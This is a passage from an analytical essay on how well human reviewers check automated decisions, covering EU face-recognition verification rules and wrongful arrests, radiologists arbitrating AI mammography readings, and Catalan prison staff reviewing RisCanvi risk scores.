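Asking people to answer before they see the system's answer does not fully protect them from its errors either. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, had 129 people judge pairs of faces, see the answer of a simulated system that was right 92.3% of the time, and then answer again. Their accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%, still well below the system's. When the system was wrong, they gave up a correct answer in 138 of 774 responses. They did so after 33% of first answers they had called guesses, but only 7% of those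 they had called definite. The photos had disappeared by then, whereas a verifier could normally look at them again.

People made the system less accurate overall, but this is not a decisive objection to the rule. Many of their mistakes were rejections of correct answers, and the rule accepts more missed matches in return for fewer false ones. That tradeoff is easier to justify when a match could lead to an arrest than when it lets staff greet a regular customer by name.

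### Talking it over or judging apart

Dowsett and Burton (2015), in *Unfamiliar Face Matching*, found that two people who discuss a pair of photos match faces more accurately than one person alone. In their hardest test, 36 students first judged faces alone and then judged new ones in pairs, talking until they agreed. The better member of each pair scored 80.6% alone on average, and the pairs scored 86.7%. With easier faces, the pairs' lead over their better member was not significant. People working alone did no better with an experimenter present, so the pairs' advantage probably did not come just from having company.

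This gain may not require discussion. *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* (Carragher and Hancock, 2026) notes that researchers have found improvements of a similar size by combining the answers of people who never spoke to each other. A strict reading of "separately" would therefore lose little accuracy and reduce the pressure to conform.

In their own first experiment, the researchers had 113 people judge the same 80 pairs of faces three times. They then formed groups of two and three by averaging different people's ratings, taking each person's ratings from a different round. On pairs that showed different people, groups of two were right 80.0% of the time, compared with an average of 75.2% for individuals in the same rounds. Groups of three were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 73.3% for individuals. Comparing the groups only with individuals' first-round score of 78.7% would hide much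 of the gain, because people became more likely to answer "same" as the session went on.

Two people's ratings correlated at about 0.54. Much of that must come from both being right, so it overstates how often they made the same mistakes. The table's assumption that two verifiers judge as if they were one person in half of cases may therefore be too pessimistic, at least for people who have not seen a system's answer.

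Averaging several people's ratings also improves accuracy when software has selected the candidates they review. Balsdon, Summersby and colleagues (2018), in *Improving face identification with specialist teams*, gave students four candidates for each passport photo. They measured accuracy as the chance that a true match gets a higher rating than a false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Averaging the ratings of three students raised accuracy from 0.873 to 0.941, and the gains levelled off at about eight people. Choosing students who had done well on earlier tests raised it further, to 0.963.

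A second opinion may help trained examiners mainly by keeping a decision from resting on one weak judgment. The Australian university UNSW (2018) reported that trained examiners did best as a group in a study, but individual scores varied widely in every group, from about 50% to 100%. Even so, a single examiner commonly presents a face identification in court. In UNSW's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018), a co-author wrote that averaging the answers of groups gave near-perfect accuracy.

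Most of these studies pooled people's ratings, so one person's strong doubt could outweigh another's weak agreement. The European rule counts only confirmations, so a verifier who is barely convinced counts as much as one who is certain, unless the organisation also records how confident each was.

### An arrest that several people could have stopped

In 2018, a thief took several watches from a shop in Detroit. A state police examiner ran a still from the shop's security video through face-recognition software, which returned an old driving-licence photo of Robert Williams. The examiner sent it to the Detroit police as a lead, with a written warning that it was not a positive identification. The police put the photo in a line-up of six and showed it to a theft-prevention contractor for the shop. She had watched the video but had not seen the theft in person, and she picked out Williams.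 Officers arrested him in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours.

The contractor relied on the same video as the software, so her choice did not separately confirm the match. If the software had picked Williams because he resembled the man in the video, she would probably notice the resemblance too. The line-up could test only whether Williams looked more like the thief than the five other men did.

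A careful second examiner might still have prevented the arrest by deciding that the image was too poor to support a match, or by finding a difference between the two faces that ruled Williams out. But studying the two images could not show where Williams had been that day. He later found a video he had posted from his car at around the time of the theft.

ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) describes a Kentucky case in which police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud after a face-recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the charges once he showed that he had not been at the bank when someone presented the cheque. His lawsuit accuses one detective of relying solely on the match, so the case does not show two reviewers making the same mistake. But a second detective comparing the same two pictures could not have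 learned from them that Osorio was not at the bank.

CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026) describes another pending case, in which a Tennessee woman spent six months in jail. Her complaint alleges that police in North Dakota treated a match as sufficient grounds for arrest without other evidence.

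In the earlier estimates, one volunteer let through 25 of every 100 false matches, and adding a second who thought the same way in half of cases would cut that to about 16. Checking where the suspect was when the crime happened would do equally well if it cleared just three in eight of the wrongly matched people who got past the first reviewer. It would also reject few true matches, since a guilty person will rarely have good evidence of being elsewhere. But it takes longer than looking at a photo, and it fails when nobody knows when the crime happened or the suspect was alone at home.

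Another part of the AI Act, Article 26, comes closer to requiring such evidence. When police use face recognition on recorded footage, it forbids them to make a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the system's output. But two officers' agreement with the match could be mistaken for further evidence, even if neither has looked at anything besides that output.

A ban on relying on the match alone also has to change what officers do. The force that arrested Osorio already had a policy of treating matches only as leads, according to his complaint. In November 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss his lawsuit, ruling that the US Constitution forbids arrests based only on an uncorroborated AI conclusion.

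### Whether the rule is worth having

The best argument for the European rule is that it makes two identifiable people answerable for a match before anyone acts on it. Logging their names could encourage them to check carefully, as the prospect of individual feedback did in the monitoring experiments, but probably only if somebody reads the log and tells them when they were wrong.

The rule also creates a pause in which the second verifier can ask what else connects the person to the event. A false match does the most harm when it leads straight to an arrest or an accusation. Article 14(5) does not require verifiers to ask that question, so an organisation would have to add it to the form they complete.

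The main danger is false assurance. Two trained people separately confirming an identification seems to add two pieces of evidence to the computer's. Their confirmations add much less if both people looked at the same blurred still and knew the system's answer, and perhaps each other's. The FBI's affidavit against Mayfield gave the same kind of false assurance. A court could judge such a file better if the log recorded what each verifier knew and what other evidence they had seen.

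The exception weakens the rule where it could matter most, because police and border authorities can detain someone over a false match. The need for speed is a reasonable ground for an exception when officers are looking for a kidnapped child in a crowd, but not when they are investigating a theft that happened months earlier. National lawmakers could limit the exception to urgent searches and keep the second check for all others.

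## Breast screening with AI as one of the readers

Breast screening programmes sent decisions to groups long before they used AI. In most of Europe, two trained readers, usually radiologists, examine each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays), and each decides whether to recall her for further tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a pair of readers arbitrates. Some centres also arbitrate when both readers want a recall, and some countries hold a consensus meeting for the same purpose.

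In double reading, either reader can raise an alarm, and arbitration then decides which alarms to drop. The EU's face-recognition rule instead lets either of two people stop a match. Screening programmes need arbitration because nearly all the women they screen are healthy. In *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (2023), de Vries, Staff and colleagues describe a Scottish service that recalled 44 of every 1,000 women and found cancer in about nine.

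According to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, some clinics in the United States and Hungary and the screening programme in the Danish capital region now use AI. It can replace one of the two readers or join them as a third. An AI reader can mistakenly flag a healthy woman or clear a woman who has cancer, and reviewers do not catch these two errors equally well.

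### When second readers can see the first answer

In the UK, a second reader can look up the first reader's opinion before deciding. To test whether this influenced second readers, de Vries and colleagues examined 83,265 sets of mammograms that 11 people had read in 81 pairings, with no AI involved. Second readers agreed more with first readers who had more experience than they did, and less with those who had less. If second readers judged independently, the order in which two people read would not affect how often they agreed. Four of the ten readers whom the researchers could test had significantly different levels of agreement when they read first and when they read second.

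Nobody recorded whether the second reader had looked at the first opinion, so the deference is only inferred from this pattern. Pairs that agreed more often did not find significantly fewer cancers, so the deference did no visible harm. But the researchers left out cancers that appeared between screenings, which are the ones a deferential second reader would miss. They also cite earlier studies in which readers who could not see each other's opinions recalled more women and found more cancers.

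Deference also reduces the arbitration workload. A pair of readers with an agreement score of 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement, sends 36 fewer cases per 1,000 to arbitration than a pair with a score of 0.4, and a manager could easily mistake that reduction for efficiency.

### Radiologists checking an AI's reading

Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, tested how radiologists treat a first reading that comes from an AI. They used mammograms from 220 women in Strasbourg, 85 of whom had cancer. The first reading came from either one of five radiologists or a commercial AI, Breast-SlimView, and always appeared as boxes drawn on the images. Four other radiologists then read every woman's mammograms and could keep, remove or add boxes. Their decision was final, with no arbitration. The researchers randomized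 whether each case came with an AI or a human first reading and, separately, whether to tell the second reader which it was.

After controlling for whether the first reading was right, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the correct answer when that reading came from the AI rather than a colleague. Sossavi and colleagues interpret this as second readers being more willing to correct errors made by the AI. Telling second readers the source of the first reading also helped. They corrected an error in 19.1% of readings when they knew the source and 13.6% when they did not. These are percentages of all readings, including those with no error to correct, so they don't measure the share of errors caught. Across the whole study, second readers corrected 213 of 446 wrong first readings (48%) and made 68 of 1,314 correct ones wrong (5%).

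And yet the final decisions were less accurate when the AI went first, at 80.8% against 85.0%. The reason is that the AI made more mistakes to begin with. On its own it was right about 74.0% of breasts, while the radiologists who read first were right about 84.5%. In 1,000 breasts, those rates give the following errors:

| First reader | Errors after the first reading | Errors after the second reading |
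|---|---|---|
| AI | 260 | 192 |
| Radiologist | 155 | 150 |

The second reader removed far more errors after an AI reading than after a radiologist's, but more errors still remained because the AI had made more to begin with. These numbers are approximate, because the paper's table of outcomes contains somewhat more first-reader errors than the accuracy figures imply. The researchers had set the AI's threshold so that it would find as many cancers as the average radiologist. At that setting, it wrongly flagged 28.5% of healthy breasts, compared with 15.5% for the radiologists.

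The doubled odds may be due more to the kind of mistake the AI made than to any special scepticism of the AI. Many of its false alarms were for harmless specks of calcium. Second readers rejected 63% of its marks on the larger specks but only 21% of its marks on benign masses. Human first readers would presumably not mark an obviously harmless speck, so their errors were probably harder to spot.

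The disclosure result is better evidence about attitudes, because the researchers randomised disclosure. But the paper doesn't make clear whether the two percentages cover only AI readings or human ones as well, so second readers may have become warier of the AI in particular or may have checked all readings more carefully.

Second readers also removed 13 of the AI's roughly 150 correct marks on cancers, but none of the radiologists' correct marks. Most of the cancers whose marks they removed were small or faint. Prejudice against AI does not seem to explain the removals, since the second reader did not know the source of six of the 13 marks. Perhaps the AI's boxes fitted the cancers less well, or the second readers had grown tired of its false alarms.

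None of these rates would apply directly to a working clinic. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* reports that radiologists flagged 59% of the examinations in a test set with many cancers, although radiologists had flagged only 34% of the same examinations in ordinary screening. Sossavi and colleagues project 208 recalls per 1,000 screens in ordinary screening with the AI first, nearly five times the Scottish rate. The comparison between the AI and the radiologists should be more reliable, because both read the same unusual mix of examinations.

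At least one of the paper's authors works for Hera-MI, which makes the AI. The paper plainly reports the product's lower accuracy, but it also finds that radiologists catch the AI's mistakes. That finding benefits a company that sells AI first readers, so it needs an independent test.

### Cancers that the AI does not mark

False alarms are easier to catch than missed cancers. In Strasbourg, second readers dismissed 49% of the false alarms but found only 38% of the cancers that the first reader had missed.

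AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a University of Nottingham experiment with a larger contrast. Ten readers judged mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, with it. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. When the AI raised a false alarm, readers correctly cleared 39% of those women, up from 21% without AI. Eye-tracking cameras showed that readers' eyes paused slightly less often, and slightly more briefly, on cancers the AI had not marked.

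This resembles the errors of omission in the flight simulator, where people with an automated aid stopped watching the gauges. But both changes would also occur if having an AI made readers less willing to recall anyone. The reader-bias study found such a shift, with radiologists who had AI advice flagging 46% of examinations instead of 59%. They found fewer of the cancers (78% instead of 84%) and cleared more of the healthy women (85% instead of 67%).

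On either explanation, a second reader who sees the AI's marks from the start offers weak protection against missing cancers the AI leaves unmarked. Programmes can avoid this by having the AI and the radiologist read separately and having people settle any differences afterwards, though the difficulty then arises in arbitration.

### Arbitrating between a radiologist and an AI

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, took the records of 50,000 women from two London screening centres, mostly from 2016, and analysed 45,602 after exclusions. They had the decisions of the two people who originally read each woman's mammograms, and simulated replacing the second reader with an AI made by Google.

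Whenever either version called for arbitration, a pair of working screening staff decided the case afresh. In total, 22 staff settled 8,732 cases. Each pair looked first at the images, including any previous mammograms, and then at the earlier opinions and the AI's boxes. One centre arbitrated only disagreements, while the other arbitrated every recall. The women had been screened years before, so the pairs' decisions did not affect anyone's care.

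Warren and colleagues counted as positive any woman diagnosed with cancer within 39 months of her mammogram, which gave 723 cases. The original screening had found 352 of these cancers. Another 136 were interval cancers, diagnosed between screenings, and the next screening round found the other 235. Some of the later cancers may have been invisible or absent at the time of the mammogram, so under this definition no reader could have detected close to 100%.

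The table shows what arbitration did in each version. "Before" counts a woman as recalled if either reader wanted to recall her.

| | Two people: before | Two people: after | One person and AI: before | One person and AI: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy women cleared | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |
| Recalled, cancer found at that screening | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Recalled, interval cancer | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
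| Recalled, cancer found at the next round | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |

After arbitration, the two versions performed similarly. The AI was a satisfactory substitute for the second reader, which was the study's main question, but it did not lead to earlier detection. Earlier detection had seemed likely before arbitration, when the first reader and the AI together had flagged about 124 of the 371 cancers diagnosed later, compared with 51 for the two human readers. After arbitration, the figures were about 31 and 21.

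### False recalls avoided and correct recalls cancelled

By the same percentages, arbitration in the AI version prevented roughly 3,900 unnecessary recalls among the 44,879 women without cancer. It also cancelled about 117 correct recalls among the 723 women with cancer, so it avoided about 33 false recalls for every correct one it cancelled.

With two human readers, arbitration avoided about 2,300 false recalls and cancelled about 56 correct ones, or 42 false recalls avoided for each correct one cancelled. Replacing a reader with the AI therefore gave the arbitrators more false alarms to remove, but also more early cancers, and they cancelled many of those recalls too. The additional cancellations included about 25 false recalls for each correct one.

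Whether 33 to one is a good trade-off depends on the harm each error causes. A false recall means worry, more imaging and sometimes a biopsy. Cancelling a correct recall can delay a diagnosis until the woman notices a symptom or returns for her next screening three years later.

However, the 117 cancelled recalls may have delayed fewer than 117 diagnoses, because a recall can also fail to find the cancer. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* reports that in a Swiss programme that did not rely on AI at the time, a consensus meeting had already discussed 26.1% of the interval cancers studied. Doctors had investigated 13.5% of all the interval cancers and found nothing. The other women whom the meeting discussed went home without further tests, so panels were dismissing correct suspicions even without AI.

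### The 93 cancers that the AI recalled and the pairs overruled

Arbitration cancelled about 117 correct recalls. The AI had recommended 93 of them, and only the first human reader had recommended the others. Of the cancers in those 93 cases, 13 were found at the original screening, 28 were interval cancers and 52 were found at the next round.

Expert readers had marked the true location of the cancer for 84 of these women, which allowed Warren and colleagues to check whether the AI had been right for the right reason:

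| What the AI had marked | Women |
|---|---|
| The cancer and nowhere else | 24 |
| The cancer and other places too | 20 |
| One of the woman's cancers but not another | 4 |
| Only the wrong place | 36 |

In the last group of cases, the AI recommended recalling women who had cancer, but it had marked something other than the cancer. The pairs who dismissed these marks were right about them. Further tests might have found the cancers by luck, but it would be harsh to count these cases as failures of review.

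The other 48 are harder to excuse, though the pairs may have had little to see. In *Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed older mammograms from women whose cancer was found at a later screening. Two AI models had marked the correct spot on some of these mammograms, taken two or four years before the diagnosis. The radiologists classed between 83% and 89% of the marked images as showing either nothing or a minimal, non-specific sign.

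That is a fair defence of the arbitrators, but it also shows a limit of the arrangement. If an AI can detect signs that people cannot see, arbitrators who check its marks by looking for those signs will overrule it in the cases where it would help most.

Warren and colleagues' figures suggest that this is roughly what happened. The pairs overruled the AI on 2,307 of the 3,124 healthy women it had recalled (74%), but on only about 21% of the women it had correctly recalled. Nearly all of this apparent good judgement came from cancers that the original readers had also found. The AI had recalled about 330 women with these cancers, and the pairs overruled it on 13 (4%). It had also recalled about 105 women whose cancers came to light later, and the pairs overruled it on 80 (76%), about the same rate as for healthy women.

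The pairs had some reasons to doubt the AI. It did not look at previous mammograms, which three-quarters of the 93 women had, compared with half of all the women whose cases went to arbitration in the AI version. A pair that saw no change since the last screening might reasonably have dismissed a mark. The AI also showed boxes without a score or explanation, and these cases had more misplaced boxes than other cancer cases. After the study, 15 of the 21 readers who answered a survey said they "somewhat trusted" the tool, the second-lowest answer available. Warren and colleagues suggest giving each box a confidence score, training the AI on previous images and telling readers how past cases turned out, but they did not test any of these changes.

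A British public research body funded the study, but Google supplied the software, employs several of the study's authors, and trained the readers to use the tool. Before the test, Google also set the AI's threshold separately for each centre, using 10,000 cases from that centre, as it would for a paying customer. A centre that installed the same AI without that tuning might get worse results.

### Half the readings and more arbitrations

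The case for an AI reader depends heavily on the time it saves. The UK has 30% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs, according to the workforce census that Warren and colleagues cite. In their study, the AI halved the number of human readings, from 91,204 to 45,602. It also increased arbitrations by 142% (from 891 to 2,158) at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, and by 22% (from 2,558 to 3,125) at the centre that already arbitrated every recall.

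Warren and colleagues estimate that reading time would fall by 40% overall, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading. Under the same assumption, their published counts give a saving closer to a third. The AI also could not process the mammograms of 8.7% of the women, for reasons such as implants, and those women would still need two human readers. The saving is large on any of these figures, and the extra arbitrations would cancel it out only if each took about as long as 25 readings.

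An earlier simulation by Sharma, Ng and colleagues (2023), *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, gave a similar range. Across 275,900 cases, arbitration rose from 3.3% to 12.3% while the human workload fell by 30% to 45%. But the researchers, some of whom worked for the company that made the AI, filled in the arbitration results from historical decisions. This assumes that arbitrators would decide the same way if they saw an AI's opinion, which the London study gives good reason to doubt.

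The hours saved and the hours added are also different kinds of work. Of the 8,732 cases that the London pairs arbitrated, 8,148 involved healthy women. Arbitrators have to stay alert through about 14 false alarms for every cancer, and they may not judge each case as carefully if a programme gives them more.

### Consensus meetings in working clinics

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports on ScreenTrustCAD, a Stockholm trial of 55,581 women. Two radiologists and an AI from the company Lunit read every mammogram without seeing one another's answers. If any of the three flagged it, two radiologists discussed the case with all the available information, including the AI's opinion, and made the real decision about whether to recall the woman.

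Because all three readers saw every case, the researchers could work out what each combination would have achieved:

| Initial readers | Flagged for discussion | Recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

Replacing one radiologist with the AI led to 21% more discussions, 4% fewer recalls and 4% more cancers found. The discussions evidently filtered out the additional false alarms. The AI alone led to little more than half as many recalls as two radiologists and found only four fewer cancers, although people still discussed everything it flagged. Under that arrangement, no doctor would look at most of the mammograms. Lunit paid part of the trial's costs, and one author had received speaker fees from the company.

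A later analysis of the same trial examined how people at the meetings responded to flags from different readers. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives the shares in the first two columns below, and the third column is their product.

| Who flagged the mammogram | Women recalled | Recalled women who had cancer | Cancers found per 1,000 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
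| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| Both radiologists, not AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |
| All three | 82.6% | 34.2% | 282 |

The meetings were three times as likely to recall a woman flagged by only one radiologist as a woman flagged by only the AI. Yet the AI's flags led to the detection of twice as many cancers per 1,000 women flagged. When both radiologists were suspicious and the AI was not, the meetings recalled most of the women, and 97.5% of those recalled did not have cancer.

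The trial hospital, Capio Sankt Göran, announced these results under the headline *10 gånger fler cancerfall hittas när AI har flaggat en mammografiundersökning* ("10 times more cancer cases are found when AI has flagged a mammogram"). That figure compares the 25% and 2.5% in the second column, which are the shares of recalled women who had cancer. The trial's actual gain in cancers found was 4%. In the same announcement, Karin Dembrower, who led the trial, said that radiologists tend to agree with one another because they see the same things.

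Dembrower and colleagues think that people at the meetings leaned towards dismissing the AI's flags because they knew two colleagues had already looked and found nothing. Hiding who had raised the flag might remove that pressure, though in Strasbourg second readers corrected fewer errors when they did not know the source. The researchers acknowledge another possible explanation, that the signs only the AI flagged were fainter and the people at the meetings picked out the few convincing ones. In that case, the 22% would overstate how reliable the AI's flags were in general.

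A German study offers a rough check because its consensus meetings followed the AI much more often. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) added an AI called Transpara to the usual two radiologists for 15,356 women. Cases sent to consensus meetings rose from 1,403 to 2,264, recalls from 689 to 838, and cancers found from 105 to 115. The meetings therefore recalled 149 of the 861 women whom only the AI had flagged, or 17%, almost four times the Stockholm share.

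The German study found about 12 cancers per 1,000 such flags, hardly more than the 10 in Stockholm, but it took 15 recalls to find each one, compared with about five in Stockholm. This suggests that the Stockholm meetings did not miss many cancers that a recall would have found. However, the two studies used different software on different populations, and the German figure is based on ten cancers. Settling the question would require the later medical records of the women whom the meetings decided not to recall, which the published Stockholm analyses did not yet include.

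It is also unclear how much the extra detections in Germany mattered. Nine of the ten cancers were invasive, but all nine were of a type that usually carries a lower risk. The AI missed 13 cancers that the radiologists found, including four of an aggressive type called triple-negative. Having both the AI and radiologists read the scans helped, because each found cancers that the other had missed.

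Radiologists seem more willing to accept an AI's assessment when it differs strongly from theirs and the decision is still their own. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, another German study, used a "safety net" that alerted radiologists when the AI rated a mammogram highly suspicious and they had not. Readers accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw (48%), which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses.

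In the same group of women, consensus meetings discussed 8,032 examinations that the AI had labelled normal. They recalled 1,905 women and found 20 cancers. If the programme had accepted the AI's label in all of these cases, it would have avoided 94 false recalls for each cancer it missed, a much better rate than arbitration achieved in London. Some programmes would still reject that trade-off, but overruling an AI's all-clear also burdens the healthy women who are called back for tests.

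The best evidence on missed cancers comes from MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial in which AI helped determine how many radiologists read each mammogram. High-risk cases went to two radiologists and the others to one, who also saw the AI's marks. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026), which covers more than 105,000 women, reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with this system and 1.76 with ordinary double reading. The trial did not test arbitration separately, but it suggests that a programme can reserve the second radiologist for the cases most likely to need one without missing more cancers.

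## Prison boards and risk scores in Spain

In Spanish prisons, the staff who review a risk score also supply the answers used to calculate it, whereas the AI in breast screening works from the images. The staff's recommendation then goes to a judge. This makes it unusually hard to tell whether the staff are checking the score or just passing it on.

Catalonia, which runs its own prisons, has used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009. Prisons elsewhere in Spain use the Table of Risk Variables, a formula from 1993, when they consider temporary release. Both tools combine weighted answers in a fixed formula, and neither uses machine learning.

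### How a RisCanvi score reaches a judge

*Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (Martínez Garay, 2025) describes how Catalan prison staff produce a prisoner's risk score. Each prisoner has a team that includes a lawyer, a psychologist, an educator and a social worker. They record evidence on the risk factors in their fields, so the lawyer covers the criminal record and the psychologist covers drug use and hostility. A short version of the tool has ten factors and rates the prisoner as low or high risk. A high rating leads to the full version, which has 43 factors and can also give a medium rating. The tool rates five risks separately, including violence in prison, breaches of leave and violent reoffending.

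A "validator", usually the team's leader, signs off the assessment and can change the risk level in the full version if it seems wrong. The team also makes proposals to the prison's treatment board, a panel of prison professionals that considers leave and moves between stricter and more open regimes. When a prisoner applies for parole or an open regime, the judge receives a report from the prison's team. Pascual (2021) reported in *El País* that RisCanvi produces part of that report in Catalonia.

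The validator, the board and the judge can therefore each depart from the score, but the most quoted figure on disagreement covers only the validator.

### What the 3.2% counts

The figure comes from a 2021 article in the newspaper *La Vanguardia*. According to the magazine Telos, the article reported that prison professionals had contradicted the algorithm in only 3.2% of the 89,638 times they had used it since 2009, or about 2,870 times. Martínez Garay, citing the same article, describes these as assessments in which staff changed the risk level by hand.

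The 3.2% figure therefore doesn't measure how often boards disagree with RisCanvi. A board can accept that a prisoner is high risk and still support leave, perhaps because he has a stable home to go to, and the 2,870 would not include that decision. The figure is a share of assessments, not prisoners, and many of the roughly 37,000 people covered were assessed more than once. If the total includes short assessments, whose result follows automatically from the answers, the rate for full assessments must be higher than 3.2%.

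Jordi Camps, who headed the prison system's rehabilitation service, gave a similar figure in AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*. He said that the algorithm and the validators agreed in at least 95% of cases, and that a prisoner's score does not determine whether he is released.

### Is the score usually right?

Some critics think the staff defer to the algorithm. Eticas Foundation's *RisCanvi, an algorithm to predict whether a prisoner will commit a violent offence* suggests that in most cases people seem to accept the algorithm's evaluation by default. Martínez Cristóbal, a legal scholar, argues that automation bias has led professionals to disregard their own judgement. These critics may be right, but a high rate of agreement between staff and the algorithm can't establish that staff are deferring to it.

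Some agreement would occur by chance, because most prisoners get the same rating. Among 2,514 people who left Catalan prisons in 2016, RisCanvi rated 73% as low risk of violent reoffending, 17% as medium and 10% as high. Two assessors who assigned ratings at random in those proportions would agree 57% of the time.

Staff may also agree with the tool because it is good. According to Eticas Foundation's *e-Riscanvi*, the Catalan authorities reported after a 16-month trial that predictions of reoffending were 75% reliable with the algorithm and 67% reliable with clinical judgement alone.

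A later audit for the Catalan government was less flattering. Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024) found that the full version had given a high rating to only 28% of the people who went on to reoffend violently, and to 10% of those who did not. Martínez Garay reports that the sample contained 2,251 assessments and that 6.76% of them were followed by violent reoffending. Together, these figures give roughly the following numbers:

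| RisCanvi rating | Reoffended violently | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| High | 42 | 208 |
| Medium or low | 110 | 1,890 |

If a high rating counts as a prediction of violence and any other rating as a prediction of no violence, the tool was wrong in about 318 cases, or 14%. Changing 3.2% of the ratings could have corrected at most 72 of these errors, so the validators would have caught less than a quarter of them. This limit is rough because the 3.2% covers every use of the tool from 2009 to 2021, not just these assessments of violent reoffending.

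A low catch rate wouldn't prove carelessness, however. As with the defendants in the COMPAS experiment, the outcome hadn't happened yet, and nothing in the files may have distinguished the 42 from the 208. Martínez Garay concludes that a low rating is a good argument for giving prisoners more freedom, but a high one is a poor argument for restricting them. But lower ratings seem reliable in large part because violent reoffending is rare. About 95% of people with a medium or low rating did not reoffend violently, compared with 93% of the whole sample.

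The tool does even worse on breaches of leave. Dribia found that the short version flagged none of the prisoners who committed one. The full version flagged 44% of them, along with 24% of those who did not. Only about 0.5% of prisoners commit a breach, so the full version would wrongly flag around 107 people for each one it rightly flagged. A board that refused leave to everyone rated high would keep many people in prison to prevent very few breaches.

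Reviewers could probably help most where the tool errs consistently in one direction. Among people who left prison in 2016 with both a mental disorder and a drug or alcohol problem, RisCanvi had rated 55% as at high risk of violent reoffending, but 8% returned to prison for a violent crime. Among people with neither problem, it had rated 2.7% as high risk, and 3.4% returned for a violent crime. A validator who knew this could be more skeptical of high ratings in the first group. Martínez Garay found no mention of the pattern in earlier publications about the tool, so staff may not know about it.

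### Changing the answers instead of the score

Staff who disagree with the tool can also change its score by adjusting the marks they enter. For *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (2024), Portela, Castillo and colleagues held group discussions with 13 people, including six who worked with the Catalan Justice Department. These professionals said they sometimes "compensate" for a high mark on one factor with a lower mark on another, so that the total matches what they think is appropriate for the prisoner.

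In the formula for violent reoffending that the paper reproduces, hostility adds three points, as many as a history of violence. Changing just the answer on hostility from yes to no therefore lowers the score by three points.

When staff adjust an assessment in this way, it counts as agreement, although they have in effect overruled the formula. Real disagreement could therefore be well above 3.2%. Six people's accounts are too few to establish how common the practice is, but a 2023 Catalan government study also suggests that the answers depend on who gives them. It found that prisons interpreted some of the factors differently.

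The practice also misleads the judge, who receives the score alongside the team's opinion. If staff chose the answers to fit their conclusion, the score only restates that opinion but looks like a second one.

The professionals worried that judges might set aside their reports in favour of the score. That would give the professionals a good reason to adjust the score instead of arguing against it in the report. Most wanted teams to review how colleagues had marked the factors, and thought experienced evaluators should use such tools together and check one another. A second person who checked the evidence for each answer would probably catch more errors than one who saw only the final risk level.

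### Lay people and professionals using the same algorithm

Portela and colleagues also ran an experiment on people making predictions alone. The participants were 541 online workers, 25 data scientists, four criminology students and 39 professionals recruited through the Justice Department. They estimated the risk that each of 11 people would return to prison within two years. To protect privacy, the researchers built the cases by mixing the records of similar prisoners.

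Most participants made a prediction, saw the algorithm's and could then revise their own. The algorithm was a machine-learning version of RisCanvi, slightly more accurate than the real one. Accuracy is again the chance of rating a person who reoffended above one who did not, so 0.5 is guessing. When the risk appeared as a percentage, the results were:

| Participants | Before seeing the algorithm's prediction | After |
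|---|---|---|
| Online workers, second round | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Online workers, third round | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Professionals, main group | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Professionals, additional group | 0.55 | 0.70 |

The algorithm alone scored 0.75 on these cases. The main group of professionals ended up with about the same score, and the additional group, in which only six people saw percentages, ended up lower. Professionals improved much less when they saw the risk as a score out of ten rather than a percentage, rising from 0.64 to 0.67 in the main group. All these results are imprecise, because only three of the 11 people had reoffended.

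The gains may also be smaller than they look. In the second round, 17 online workers who never saw the algorithm's prediction scored 0.65, almost as high as those who had its help. Portela and colleagues suggest that people who expected help may have put less effort into their first answers. If so, asking reviewers to judge a case before seeing the AI's answer will work less well when they know it is coming.

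The professionals and criminology students revised 37% of their predictions, compared with about 26% for online workers and 13% for data scientists. The size of the revisions depended more on how many cases the person had already seen than on whether the algorithm had judged the case well. As the session went on, even people's first predictions moved closer to the algorithm's.

Prison staff who have used RisCanvi for years may have learned to rate risk much as the tool does. Their own judgement would then tend to match its ratings even when they weren't deferring to it, and would be little use for catching its errors.

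### The argument over RisCanvi

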